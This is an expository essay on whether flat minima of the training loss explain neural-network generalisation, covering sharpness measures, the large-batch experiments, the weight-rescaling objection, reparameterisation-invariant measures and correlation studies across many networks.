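# Flat minima as an explanation of generalisation, within the training data's range and beyond it

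## Loss surfaces, sharpness and two kinds of generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers, averaged over a set of training examples. Plotted against the weights, the training loss forms a surface with one horizontal dimension per weight, and a trained network sits at or near a low point on it. Since the 1990s, some researchers have held that a network predicts new data better if the surface around that point is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than if it is steep. Much of the dispute over this claim arises because "flat" and "new data" can each mean several things.

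The standard training procedure is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The step size η, also called the learning rate, scales the move. Computing the gradient over all the training data is slow, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put the usual batch at 32 to 512 examples. The estimate is noisy, and some explanations of where training ends up rely partly on this noise.

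Researchers evaluate a trained network on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. The test error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong, and it estimates the probability of a mistake on a fresh example. The standard theory assumes that training examples and fresh examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on fresh examples and the error on the training set.

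### Networks that can memorise their data

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions a model can represent is limited enough. This guarantee does not cover a model that could fit any labels, because a good fit to the training data is no evidence that such a model has found a real pattern.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels. They trained an Inception network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. Without any of the usual methods for limiting overfitting, the network classified every training image correctly and reached 85.75% accuracy on the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with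 the same settings. The network matched every random label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. Two of the usual methods, cropping the images at random and penalising large weights, raised test accuracy on the true labels only to 89.05%, so they do not explain most of the network's generalisation.

The architecture and the training error together cannot explain good prediction, since both were the same in the two cases. Even with correct labels, some settings of the weights fit every training example and fail on new ones. Training mostly avoids these settings, and an explanation has to name some property of the solution that training reaches. Sterkenburg and colleagues review several candidates, including small weights and smoothness of the learned function. Flatness is another candidate.

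### Three measures of sharpness

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) says that the notion is not well defined and varies slightly between works. Three versions recur. In what follows, L(w) is the training loss at weights w, and δ is a small change to them.

- Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all changes δ of length at most ρ, where ρ is a radius that the researcher chooses.
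- Average sharpness is the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) when δ is random noise, for instance Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each weight.
- Curvature measures come from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum over all directions.

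At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for small δ the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ. If δ has length ρ and points in the steepest direction, the rise is ½ρ²λmax. If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each coordinate, the mean rise is ½ρ² times the trace of H. Worst-case sharpness with a small radius therefore tracks λmax, and average sharpness tracks the trace. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proved that, as ρ shrinks, penalising the worst-case rise during training favours the minimum with the smallest λmax, and penalising the average rise favours the one with the smallest trace.

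Worst-case and average sharpness can rank two minima differently, so saying that one network is flatter than another means little without specifying the measure. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might have one minimum with curvature 100 in a single direction and none in the others, and a second with curvature 1 in all 1,000 directions. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise in loss is 0.5 at the first and 0.005 at the second, so the first is a hundred times sharper by that measure. The average rise is 0.5 at the first and 5 at the second, which makes the second ten times sharper.

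The radius over which sharpness is measured also matters. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, paired four sharpness measures with four measures of model complexity and checked how well each pair accounted for generalisation gaps across many trained networks. Sharpness measured over a larger radius often did much better than curvature at the point itself, which sometimes failed altogether. The choice of radius usually mattered far more than the choice between λmax and trace. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that when training stops short of a minimum, the slope dominates the worst-case rise for small ρ, so the same formula measures the size of the gradient and hardly reflects curvature. Some researchers use adaptive sharpness,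 which scales the weight changes to the size of each weight, because one can often rescale a network's weights in a way that changes its ordinary sharpness but not its predictions.

### Why a flat minimum might predict better

Keskar and colleagues illustrate the more intuitive argument with a sketch of two curves, one for the loss on the training data and one for the loss on new data. Both losses are functions of the network's weights, and their surfaces are similar but not identical. Training finds a low point on the training surface, but the network's loss on new data is the height of the other surface at the same weights. If the second surface is a slightly shifted copy of the first, the shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum.

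Suppose a model has a single weight w and its training loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature. Training then ends at w = 0. If the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, ½h(w − 0.1)², then at w = 0 it exceeds its minimum by ½ × h × 0.01. This excess is 0.005 for a flat minimum with h = 1 and 0.5 for a sharp one with h = 100.

The example assumes that flat and sharp minima move by the same distance, but they need not. If the two surfaces differ by a fixed slope, so that the test loss is ½hw² − 0.1w, the test minimum lies at w = 0.1/h and the excess loss at w = 0 is 0.005/h. That is still 0.005 for h = 1, but only 0.00005 for h = 100, so the sharp minimum now has the lower excess loss. Higher curvature increases the loss caused by a given displacement, but it also reduces the displacement caused by a given slope. The shifted-surface picture is therefore a reason to look for a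 link between flatness and prediction, but it cannot establish one without an account of how the two surfaces differ.

The second argument is older and is based on description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) observe in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that the weights at a sharp minimum must be recorded precisely, since a small rounding error would spoil the fit. At a flat minimum, coarse values are enough, and they take fewer bits to record. The minimum description length principle, a formal relative of Occam's razor, is to choose models with short descriptions, on the expectation that they will predict better.

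Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fix a tolerable training error and draw a box around the weights, with one edge per weight, inside which the error stays tolerable. If Δ is half the length of an edge, describing that weight takes about −log Δ bits, and the network's total is the sum over its weights. A weight that may vary by 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one that may vary by only 1/1,024 takes 10, so a network of 1,000 such weights takes 3,000 or 10,000 bits. The largest box gives the shortest description, so their training method minimises the error plus a multiple of the bit count. They also require the permitted change in each weight to disturb the output equally, because this gives the shortest expected description for a box of given volume. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) stresses this condition from their 1997 paper, because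 flatness alone does not ensure a short description.

Their first experiment used a very small problem: deciding whether a point in the plane lay to the right of a line, given 200 noisy training points. Noise made an error rate of at least 9.27% unavoidable. Ten ordinarily trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten networks trained by the new method were at most 0.25 points above it. The new method had in effect deleted every hidden unit except one, which was all the task needed.

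The argument behind the method depends on assumptions that are harder to test. One is that the low points of the training error lie close to the weights that the full, noisy relationship between inputs and outputs would favour. Another is that those favoured weights do not themselves need high precision, which assumes much of what one would like to show. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) notes that the method applies the principle less directly than usual, since the principle is ordinarily used to search for the shortest description of the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general difficulty for arguments from simplicity, which is that the length of a description depends on the code, so changing the code can make a long description short. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single model to a small generalisation gap, though there are such theorems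 for whole classes of models. The known bounds for a single model rely on a prior, and they are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under it.

### Two claims, and two strengths of the first

Flatness can explain why trained networks predict well only if flat solutions generalise and training tends to find them. Authors often present these two claims as one. The "flat minima hypothesis" in *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), for example, is that the noise in SGD steers training toward flat minima, which generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) and *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) treat the two claims separately.

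Separating the two claims is useful because either could be true without the other. Training might favour flat minima that predict badly, or flat minima might all predict well while ordinary training ends somewhere else. In the second case, one would want a method that deliberately seeks flat minima, such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Comparing trained networks also gives little evidence about the minima that training never reaches.

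Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the claim that flat solutions generalise. In the strong form, sharpness correlates with test error across models closely enough to suggest a causal relation. In the weak form, the flattest models generalise well, while sharper models may do well or badly. The weak form is therefore consistent with a sharp network that predicts accurately, but finding that the flattest network predicts badly would refute it.

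Researchers usually test the strong form with a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. A pair agrees if the sharper model also has the higher test error, and disagrees if it has the lower. τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1, when the models have the same order by sharpness and by test error, through 0, when there is no association, to −1, when one order is the reverse of the other.

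Vardhan and colleagues proved a version of the weak form in one setting, using the trace to measure sharpness. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, and the network has one hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples. Many solutions reach zero training loss in this setting, but only some do well on new data. If the labels carry little noise and the network can approximate the true relationship well, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small loss on new data. They also identified a class of bad solutions that no rescaling of the weights can make flattest. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, the trace at these solutions exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number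 of examples, up to logarithmic terms. The theorem covers only solutions whose trace is near the minimum, so it gives no guarantee for a network that is merely flatter than another.

The success of sharpness as a training penalty is weaker evidence for the strong form than it looks. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Weight decay often improves test accuracy, yet the size of the weights does not always reliably indicate which of many trained networks predicts best. Similarly, a method that lowers sharpness can improve test accuracy even if sharpness does not explain why some networks generalise better than others.

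### Within the range of the data and beyond it

The word "interpolation" has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature. In theoretical papers, an interpolating solution is one with zero training loss; a plainer name is "exact fit". In the older sense, interpolation is prediction at points between the data points, and its opposite is extrapolation. A curve can pass through every data point and still predict badly between them.

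With one input variable, a new point is within the training data's range if it lies between the smallest and largest training values. With many variables, the natural extension is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this definition works poorly in high dimensions, because new points rarely fall inside the hull. For points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only if the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. That is about 11 trillion points at d = 100, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The share of real images inside the hull also falls quickly as dimensions are added. After a random projection of CIFAR-10 to 10 dimensions, 89% of test images lay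 inside the hull of the training images, compared with 41% at 20 dimensions and 15% at 30. By this definition, almost every prediction an image classifier makes is an extrapolation, including its correct predictions on an ordinary test set.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that membership of the training data's convex hull should be examined in the activity of a network's last hidden layer rather than in the raw dimensions. This activity occupies a space of far fewer dimensions, where most test points do lie inside the hull. But Bonnasse-Gahot also concluded, in agreement with the earlier paper, that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

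A more useful definition of range is based on the distribution the data come from. A new example is within the range if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, wherever it lies relative to the hull. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, and researchers call test data from a shifted distribution out-of-distribution (OOD). Some shifts are mild, such as a change in the proportions of the same kinds of image. Extrapolation here means the extreme case, where the new inputs come from regions the training data do not cover. For example, a curve fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 extrapolates when it is evaluated at 3.

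As Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the intuition for flatness, a flat minimum should still have low loss when the loss surface moves, whether the test sample is a new draw from the same distribution or comes from a different one. These two movements have different causes. When the training and test samples come from one distribution, their loss surfaces are averages over similar examples and get closer as the samples grow. Under distribution shift, the test surface is an average over different inputs, so more data from the original training distribution will not bring the two surfaces closer, and the test surface need not look like a displaced copy of the training surface.

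Sharpness is also computed from the training inputs. In the setting of Vardhan and colleagues, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training examples. The training inputs are a reasonable sample of new inputs from the same distribution, but the average may contain no information about inputs from elsewhere. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is negative for every training example adds nothing to the network's output on those examples, the training loss or the trace. Yet the unit can change the prediction by any amount on an input outside the training range that activates it.

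## Large-batch training and the objection from rescaled weights

Keskar and colleagues applied the flat-minimum idea to a practical problem in large-batch training. With a large batch, many processors can share the work of computing each gradient, so training could finish much sooner. But practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data than those trained with small batches, even though both fitted the training data about equally well.

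### The large-batch experiments

Keskar and colleagues compared small and large batches on six combinations of network and dataset. Two of the networks were fully connected (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next). One classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other classified speech sounds (TIMIT). The other four combinations were a shallow and a deep image classifier, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The small batch was always 256 examples. The large batch was a tenth of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step for each weight separately, and trained until the loss stopped improving. They ran each combination five times from different random starting weights, and the table gives the means.

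| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
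| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

The sharpness figures come from a version of worst-case sharpness. The researchers searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest training loss and computed

100 × (max L(w + δ) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)),

where each weight wᵢ may change by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1), with ε = 0.001 in the table. When the training loss is close to zero, a value of 205 means that the loss can rise by about 2.05. A network that gave equal probability to all ten digits would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Tiny changes to the weights can therefore take the large-batch MNIST network most of the way to the loss of a blind guess, while the small-batch network's loss rises by only about 0.01. These are lower limits, because the search took only ten steps and may have missed the highest point in the box.

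Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around large-batch solutions climbed quickly only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in one example. When they limited the search to 100 random directions, all the sharpness values fell, but the large-batch networks were still 12 to 84 times sharper than the small-batch ones.

The sharper network in each row is less accurate, but the relationship between sharpness and accuracy is much looser across rows. The large-batch MNIST network is 167 times sharper than its small-batch counterpart and 0.22 percentage points less accurate, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network is only 9 times sharper and 3.13 points less accurate. The datasets differ in difficulty, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a given increase in sharpness lowers accuracy by a fixed amount. On TIMIT, the small-batch network reached 99.99% accuracy on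 the training data and the large-batch network 98.35%, so some of the gap in their test accuracy may have nothing to do with the shape of the minimum.

### Gradient noise

Keskar and colleagues suggested that small-batch training finds flatter minima because its gradient estimates are noisier. The standard deviation of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so going from 256 examples to 5,000 makes it about 4.4 times smaller. Near a sharp minimum, a small noisy step can raise the loss a lot, and a few such steps may carry the weights out of the basin, the region from which gradient descent would lead back to that minimum. The same steps have little effect in a flat basin. On this account, small-batch training keeps leaving sharp basins until it reaches a flat one, while large-batch training has too little noise to leave the basin where it first settles.

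Several of their observations fit this explanation. Test accuracy dropped markedly once the batch size exceeded a threshold of about 500 examples for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and 15,000 for the TIMIT network. Small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch ones. Early in training, the two methods passed through equally sharp regions. As the loss fell, sharpness rose rapidly in the large-batch runs but stayed roughly level and then declined in the small-batch runs.

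In the most direct test, a warm start, the researchers trained a network with the small batch for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each of the 100 saved points. Runs that began from the first few epochs ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, while later starts led to flatter minima and better predictions. The early small-batch phase evidently brings the weights to a region from which even large-batch training finds a good solution. But the good regions were also far from the network's initial weights, and they may have had other things in common besides flatness, so the experiment cannot show that flatness made them good.

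A later result also casts doubt on the idea that noise generally leads SGD to flat minima. According to a 2026 research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, SGD has no inherent bias towards flat minima, and the structure of the noise in the data determines where it ends up.

### Closing the gap

A large batch also means fewer updates. On 50,000 images, one epoch takes 196 steps with a batch of 256 and 10 with a batch of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argues that this shortage of updates causes the accuracy gap. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted the number of updates. This explanation could hold even though Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, because a run can reach a low training loss after few updates and stop close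 to where it began, when many more updates at a high learning rate would have taken it elsewhere.

Retuning the learning rate also works. The survey reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images when the learning rate was raised in proportion to the batch size, after a warm-up period at lower rates. This result is compatible with the gradient-noise account. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one example, a step with learning rate η and batch size B has noise of variance η²σ²/B. Covering a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the noise accumulated on the way is proportional to ησ²/B. Doubling both η and B leaves this unchanged. The experiments are therefore evidence against batch size itself as the cause, but gradient noise could still be the cause.

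The remedies that Keskar and colleagues tried pose a harder problem for flatness. They trained the four image classifiers with data augmentation, which adds shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images. The two deep large-batch networks then beat small-batch networks trained on the same augmented data, by 0.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, and the other two came within about 1.5 points. Yet the large-batch networks' minima were still sharp. The deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% accuracy with a sharpness of 271, whereas the small-batch network trained without augmentation reached 63.08% with a sharpness of 12.83.

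Keskar and colleagues also tried taking three optimisation steps on each batch, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. On TIMIT this raised large-batch accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, while sharpness tripled from 311 to 928. They concluded that the remedies had not fully solved the problem because the solutions were still sensitive to changes in the weights. They were thus treating sharpness as a defect in itself. If the aim is to explain test accuracy, these results are counterexamples to the strong flatness claim, that sharpness and test error rise together.

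The original pattern does recur under ordinary training. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a small-batch network reached 85.78% test accuracy with a λmax of 0.19, and a large-batch one reached 84.17% with a λmax of 2.24. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.005 to the weights raised the loss by 158% in the small-batch network and by 1,932% in the large-batch one. These percentages exaggerate the contrast if the large-batch network had a lower loss before the noise was added, but the eigenvalues also indicate that the small-batch network's minimum was flatter.

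### Identical functions with different sharpness

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. Therefore, multiplying all the weights into a unit by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α changes the sharpness but not the network's predictions.

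The smallest network with this property has one weight u into a ReLU unit and one weight v out of it. Suppose it trains on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive u, its output on this example is uv, and the squared-error loss is L = ½(uv − 1)². Every such pair with uv = 1 fits the example exactly. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both leave positive inputs unchanged and map negative inputs to zero, so they make the same prediction on every input.

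The second derivatives of this loss are v² with respect to u, u² with respect to v, and 2uv − 1 for the mixed term, which equals 1 at an exact fit. The Hessian there is

H = [ v²  1 ; 1  u² ],

with eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². The largest eigenvalue and the trace are both u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16.06 at (4, 0.25). At (100, 0.01) it is just over 10,000.

Dinh and colleagues proved that, in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into one that makes the same predictions but has an arbitrarily large λmax, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting the steep directions instead of measuring only the steepest does not avoid the problem.

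Worst-case sharpness over a fixed radius fails in a similar way. At (1, 1), a change of length 0.1 raises the loss by at most about 0.01. At the equivalent point (0.1, 10), a change of the same length can set u to zero, which makes the network output zero and raises the loss to 0.5. In general, rescaling can shrink a layer's weights until the permitted change is large enough to set them all to zero. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar counterexample to the random-direction version of Keskar's measure, at least for ordinary ReLU networks.

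The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum is infinite at every minimum of such a network, so it cannot be used to rank any two minima. In the example, the region where the loss stays below some small tolerance is a strip along the curve uv = 1. The strip narrows as u grows, but too slowly for its total area to be finite.

These results refute the claim that a solution needs low raw curvature to predict well, because for any flat network there is a very sharp one with the same accuracy. They do not refute the weak form of the flatness claim, which concerns only the flattest solutions. Along the curve uv = 1, the trace u² + v² has no upper limit, but it never falls below 2. Rescaling a network that predicts badly can make it flatter only down to the lowest value on its own curve. If that value is 50, and the lowest value for some good network is 2, the flattest solution is still a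 good one. Rescaling alone therefore does not produce a flat solution that generalises badly. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) produces one with a different construction, for two-layer networks.

This limit on the objection depends on how the network represents its weights. The common technique of weight normalisation writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, and training adjusts the scale s and the vector v separately. Doubling v does not change the predictions but divides the curvature with respect to v by four. As Dinh and colleagues point out, enlarging v can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily flat in v, even one that predicts badly. More generally, a change of coordinates for the weights can make almost any minimum flat or sharp, so a statement about flatness has a definite meaning only for a given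 choice of coordinates.

### Whether training reaches rescaled solutions

The objection from rescaled weights still applies even though nobody trains a network and then multiplies half its weights by 100, because training often leaves comparable networks with weights at different scales. Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima that standard training finds, the flatter ones had tended to generalise better.

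In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps never changes u² − v². The gradient moves u at a rate −(uv − 1)v and v at a rate −(uv − 1)u, so u² and v² change by the same amount. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), where the trace is 2. A run that starts at (4, 0.2) ends very close to (4, 0.25), where the trace is about 16. Both learn the same function, and the difference in sharpness comes from the starting weights. Sharpness also depends on the algorithm. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) covers a family of losses that includes this one. In that family, a minimum is flattest exactly when the conserved quantities are zero, and the flattest minima attract normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length before taking a step. According to *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a study of the recent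 training algorithm Muon, such differences in scale frequently distort comparisons between networks trained with different algorithms.

Rescaled weights may have affected the large-batch experiments too. All six of Keskar's networks used batch normalisation, which standardises the input to each unit over the batch. Multiplying the weights that feed such a unit by a constant has almost no effect on the network's output, but it lowers the curvature with respect to those weights by the square of the constant. Small-batch training moved the weights 3 to 10 times as far from their starting values as large-batch training did. If it also left them several times larger, part of the measured difference in sharpness reflects the size of the weights rather than what the networks had learned. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* counts batch normalisation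 as a partial safeguard, on the grounds that it constrains the scale of the weights. The analysis by Dinh and colleagues suggests the reverse, since the scale can change freely when the output doesn't depend on it.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

The obvious repair is adaptive sharpness, which replaces w + δ with w + |w|⊙δ, where ⊙ multiplies weight by weight. A δᵢ of 0.01 now means a change of 1% in weight i. Suppose that multiplying each weight by a positive constant, w′ = Dw, never changes the function. Then

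L(w′ + |w′|⊙δ) = L(D(w + |w|⊙δ)) = L(w + |w|⊙δ),

so each relative change δ has the same effect at both points, and adaptive sharpness is equal at both. In the two-weight example, the matching version of the trace multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight. It is u²v² + v²u², which equals 2 at (1, 1), at (4, 0.25) and at every other exact fit.

Keskar's box was a partial step in this direction, because its width grows with |wᵢ| + 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this reduces the dependence on scale without removing it. For a weight of 100, the width is nearly proportional to the weight. For a weight of 0.01, the added 1 dominates, so the width is almost the same as for a weight of zero. Most weights in large networks are much smaller than 1, so in practice the correction is slight.

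Some flatness measures stay the same under one kind of rescaling but change under another. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies curvature by the squared length of a layer's weight vector. This product stays the same when one rescales a whole layer, but it can change when one rescales a single unit. For instance, a network might have two hidden units with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5), and the same single training example as before. The incoming weights have a squared length of 2 and a curvature of 0.5, so the product is 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 raises the product to about 4.5 without changing the function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) makes this criticism of several supposedly invariant measures. The later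 version in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) does not change under either kind of rescaling.

Another group of measures uses distance between predictions instead of distance between weights. Under the Fisher metric, a weight change is large if it greatly alters the probabilities the network assigns to possible outputs. An early example is the Fisher–Rao norm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues list among the invariant measures. Its square is wᵀFw, where F is the Fisher matrix. If we assume Gaussian noise of variance 1 around the output of the two-weight network, the squared norm is 4(uv)², which equals 4 at every exact fit. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) continues this line of work.

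At an exact fit with squared-error loss, the Fisher matrix under this noise model equals the Hessian, since both are the average of the same products of output gradients. The curvature of the loss, measured in Fisher distances, is therefore 1 at every exact fit, in every direction that affects the training outputs. This measure is unaffected by rescaling, but it can distinguish good solutions from bad ones only by counting those directions. A useful Fisher-based measure also needs other information, such as the size of the weights in the Fisher–Rao norm.

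It may also be useful to count the directions in which the loss curves. *Flatness After All?* proposes a "soft rank" of the Hessian, which is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably. Rescaling the weights multiplies the Hessian on both sides by an invertible matrix, which can change every nonzero eigenvalue but not their number.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) removes the symmetries before measuring flatness. All weight settings that a symmetry connects become a single point in a new space, the quotient, and flatness is the trace of the Hessian there. In the two-weight example, the whole curve uv = 1 becomes one point. For exact fits under squared-error loss, Miyagawa proves that if small displacements from a solution do not grow on average under SGD, its quotient trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning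 rate. The bound depends on the same ratio as the noise argument, and it allows sharper solutions for larger batches. In a test with a ten-unit network and 25 training examples, all 11 combinations of batch size and learning rate that met the stability condition also satisfied the bound.

A low quotient trace in turn limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, averaged over the training examples. The limit also depends on other quantities, including the size of the first layer's weights. A guarantee about new data also requires assuming that new inputs usually lie close to training inputs, so the argument does not apply to inputs far from the training data.

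Even the quotient does not determine which measure is correct, because a trace requires a rule for measuring distance, and Miyagawa takes that rule as given. Suppose the correct output in the two-weight example is 3. The loss ½(p − 3)² has curvature 1 at the solution if distance is measured by the product p = uv, and curvature 9 if it is measured by the logarithm of p. Rescaling affects neither rule, yet in a larger network they could rank two solutions differently. Invariance is therefore a minimum requirement, and whether an invariant measure predicts test error has to be tested separately. Adaptive sharpness, for example, does not reliably predict it on modern models.

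### Correlations across many networks

Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early test, reported in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained thousands of image classifiers with varied settings and compared some 40 measures by how well each ranked the networks' generalisation gaps. Measures based on sharpness were among the best. For several years, this result was a main piece of evidence that the pattern in the large-batch experiments held more widely.

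Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because it can hide failures. Suppose a measure's rank correlation τ with the generalisation gap is 0.8 in nine kinds of comparison, such as between networks of different depth, and −0.8 in a tenth. The average is still 0.64, even though a causal explanation should not reverse in any of the ten. They proposed judging a measure largely by its worst cases instead.

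More recent evidence suggests that such failures are easy to produce. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed on trained networks are fragile. A small change in the learning rate, or a switch between variants of SGD, can alter a measure's value or trend while hardly affecting the network. Such changes can even reverse the direction in which the path norm, a widely used measure, moves as the training set grows. Andriushchenko and colleagues also cite work from 2022 in which λmax did not always predict generalisation, even among networks trained by standard methods.

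### A property of the learned function

Bennett goes further in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026). Rescaling can raise the Hessian of any minimum a hundredfold without changing a single prediction, and Bennett infers that the geometry of the weights cannot cause anything. On this view, the real cause of generalisation is "weakness", a property of what the network does, defined as the volume of possible completions compatible with the learned function. A weak rule fits the examples while ruling out as little as possible beyond them. For the examples 2, 4 and 8, "even number" is weaker than "power of two", because more numbers satisfy it.

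The theory is older than this paper. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) already cites earlier work for the result that choosing the weakest rule maximises the probability of generalising. A rule's simplicity, by contrast, depends on the language it is written in, though simplicity can still correlate with generalisation if that language happens to give weak rules short forms. Bennett argues the same way about flatness, with the coordinates of the weights in place of the language.

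The rescaling argument shows that raw curvature does not cause test accuracy, since rescaling can change the curvature and leave accuracy where it was. The argument does not extend to every geometric quantity. In the two-weight network, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach for a given product p = uv is 2p. This minimum describes the shape of the loss surface, but it depends only on the function, so rescaling cannot inflate it. Any measure that stays the same whenever the function does is a property of the learned function, so showing that such a property explains generalisation would not rule out flatness in this sense.

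Bennett's experimental evidence is weaker than the conclusion. On MNIST, an accuracy difference between batch sizes shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. Bennett calls this difference a large-batch advantage, which taken literally is the reverse of Keskar's finding, and infers that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder and not a cause. This does not follow, because with 60,000 examples nearly any sensible method classifies about 98% of MNIST digits correctly, which leaves little difference for any cause to explain. Causes also often matter more in some conditions than in others. Fan and colleagues found that adding training data changes which minima are large, so an account based on the loss surface could predict an effect that varies with dataset size.

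The other experiment compared 100 networks with identical architecture and training. On MNIST, the correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, while simplicity did not predict generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the correlation for weakness was 0.384. If the sharpness figure means what it appears to mean, sharper networks generalised worse, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. Weakness was more strongly correlated with generalisation, but a correlation of 0.374 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. With 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the strength of the correlation is roughly 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and 0.03 to 0.40 for sharpness, so the two overlap considerably. As with sharpness, the correlation does not prove that weakness causes better generalisation. The study gives a reason to test weakness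 on larger models and harder data, where it might do well, but it does not establish that flatness is irrelevant.

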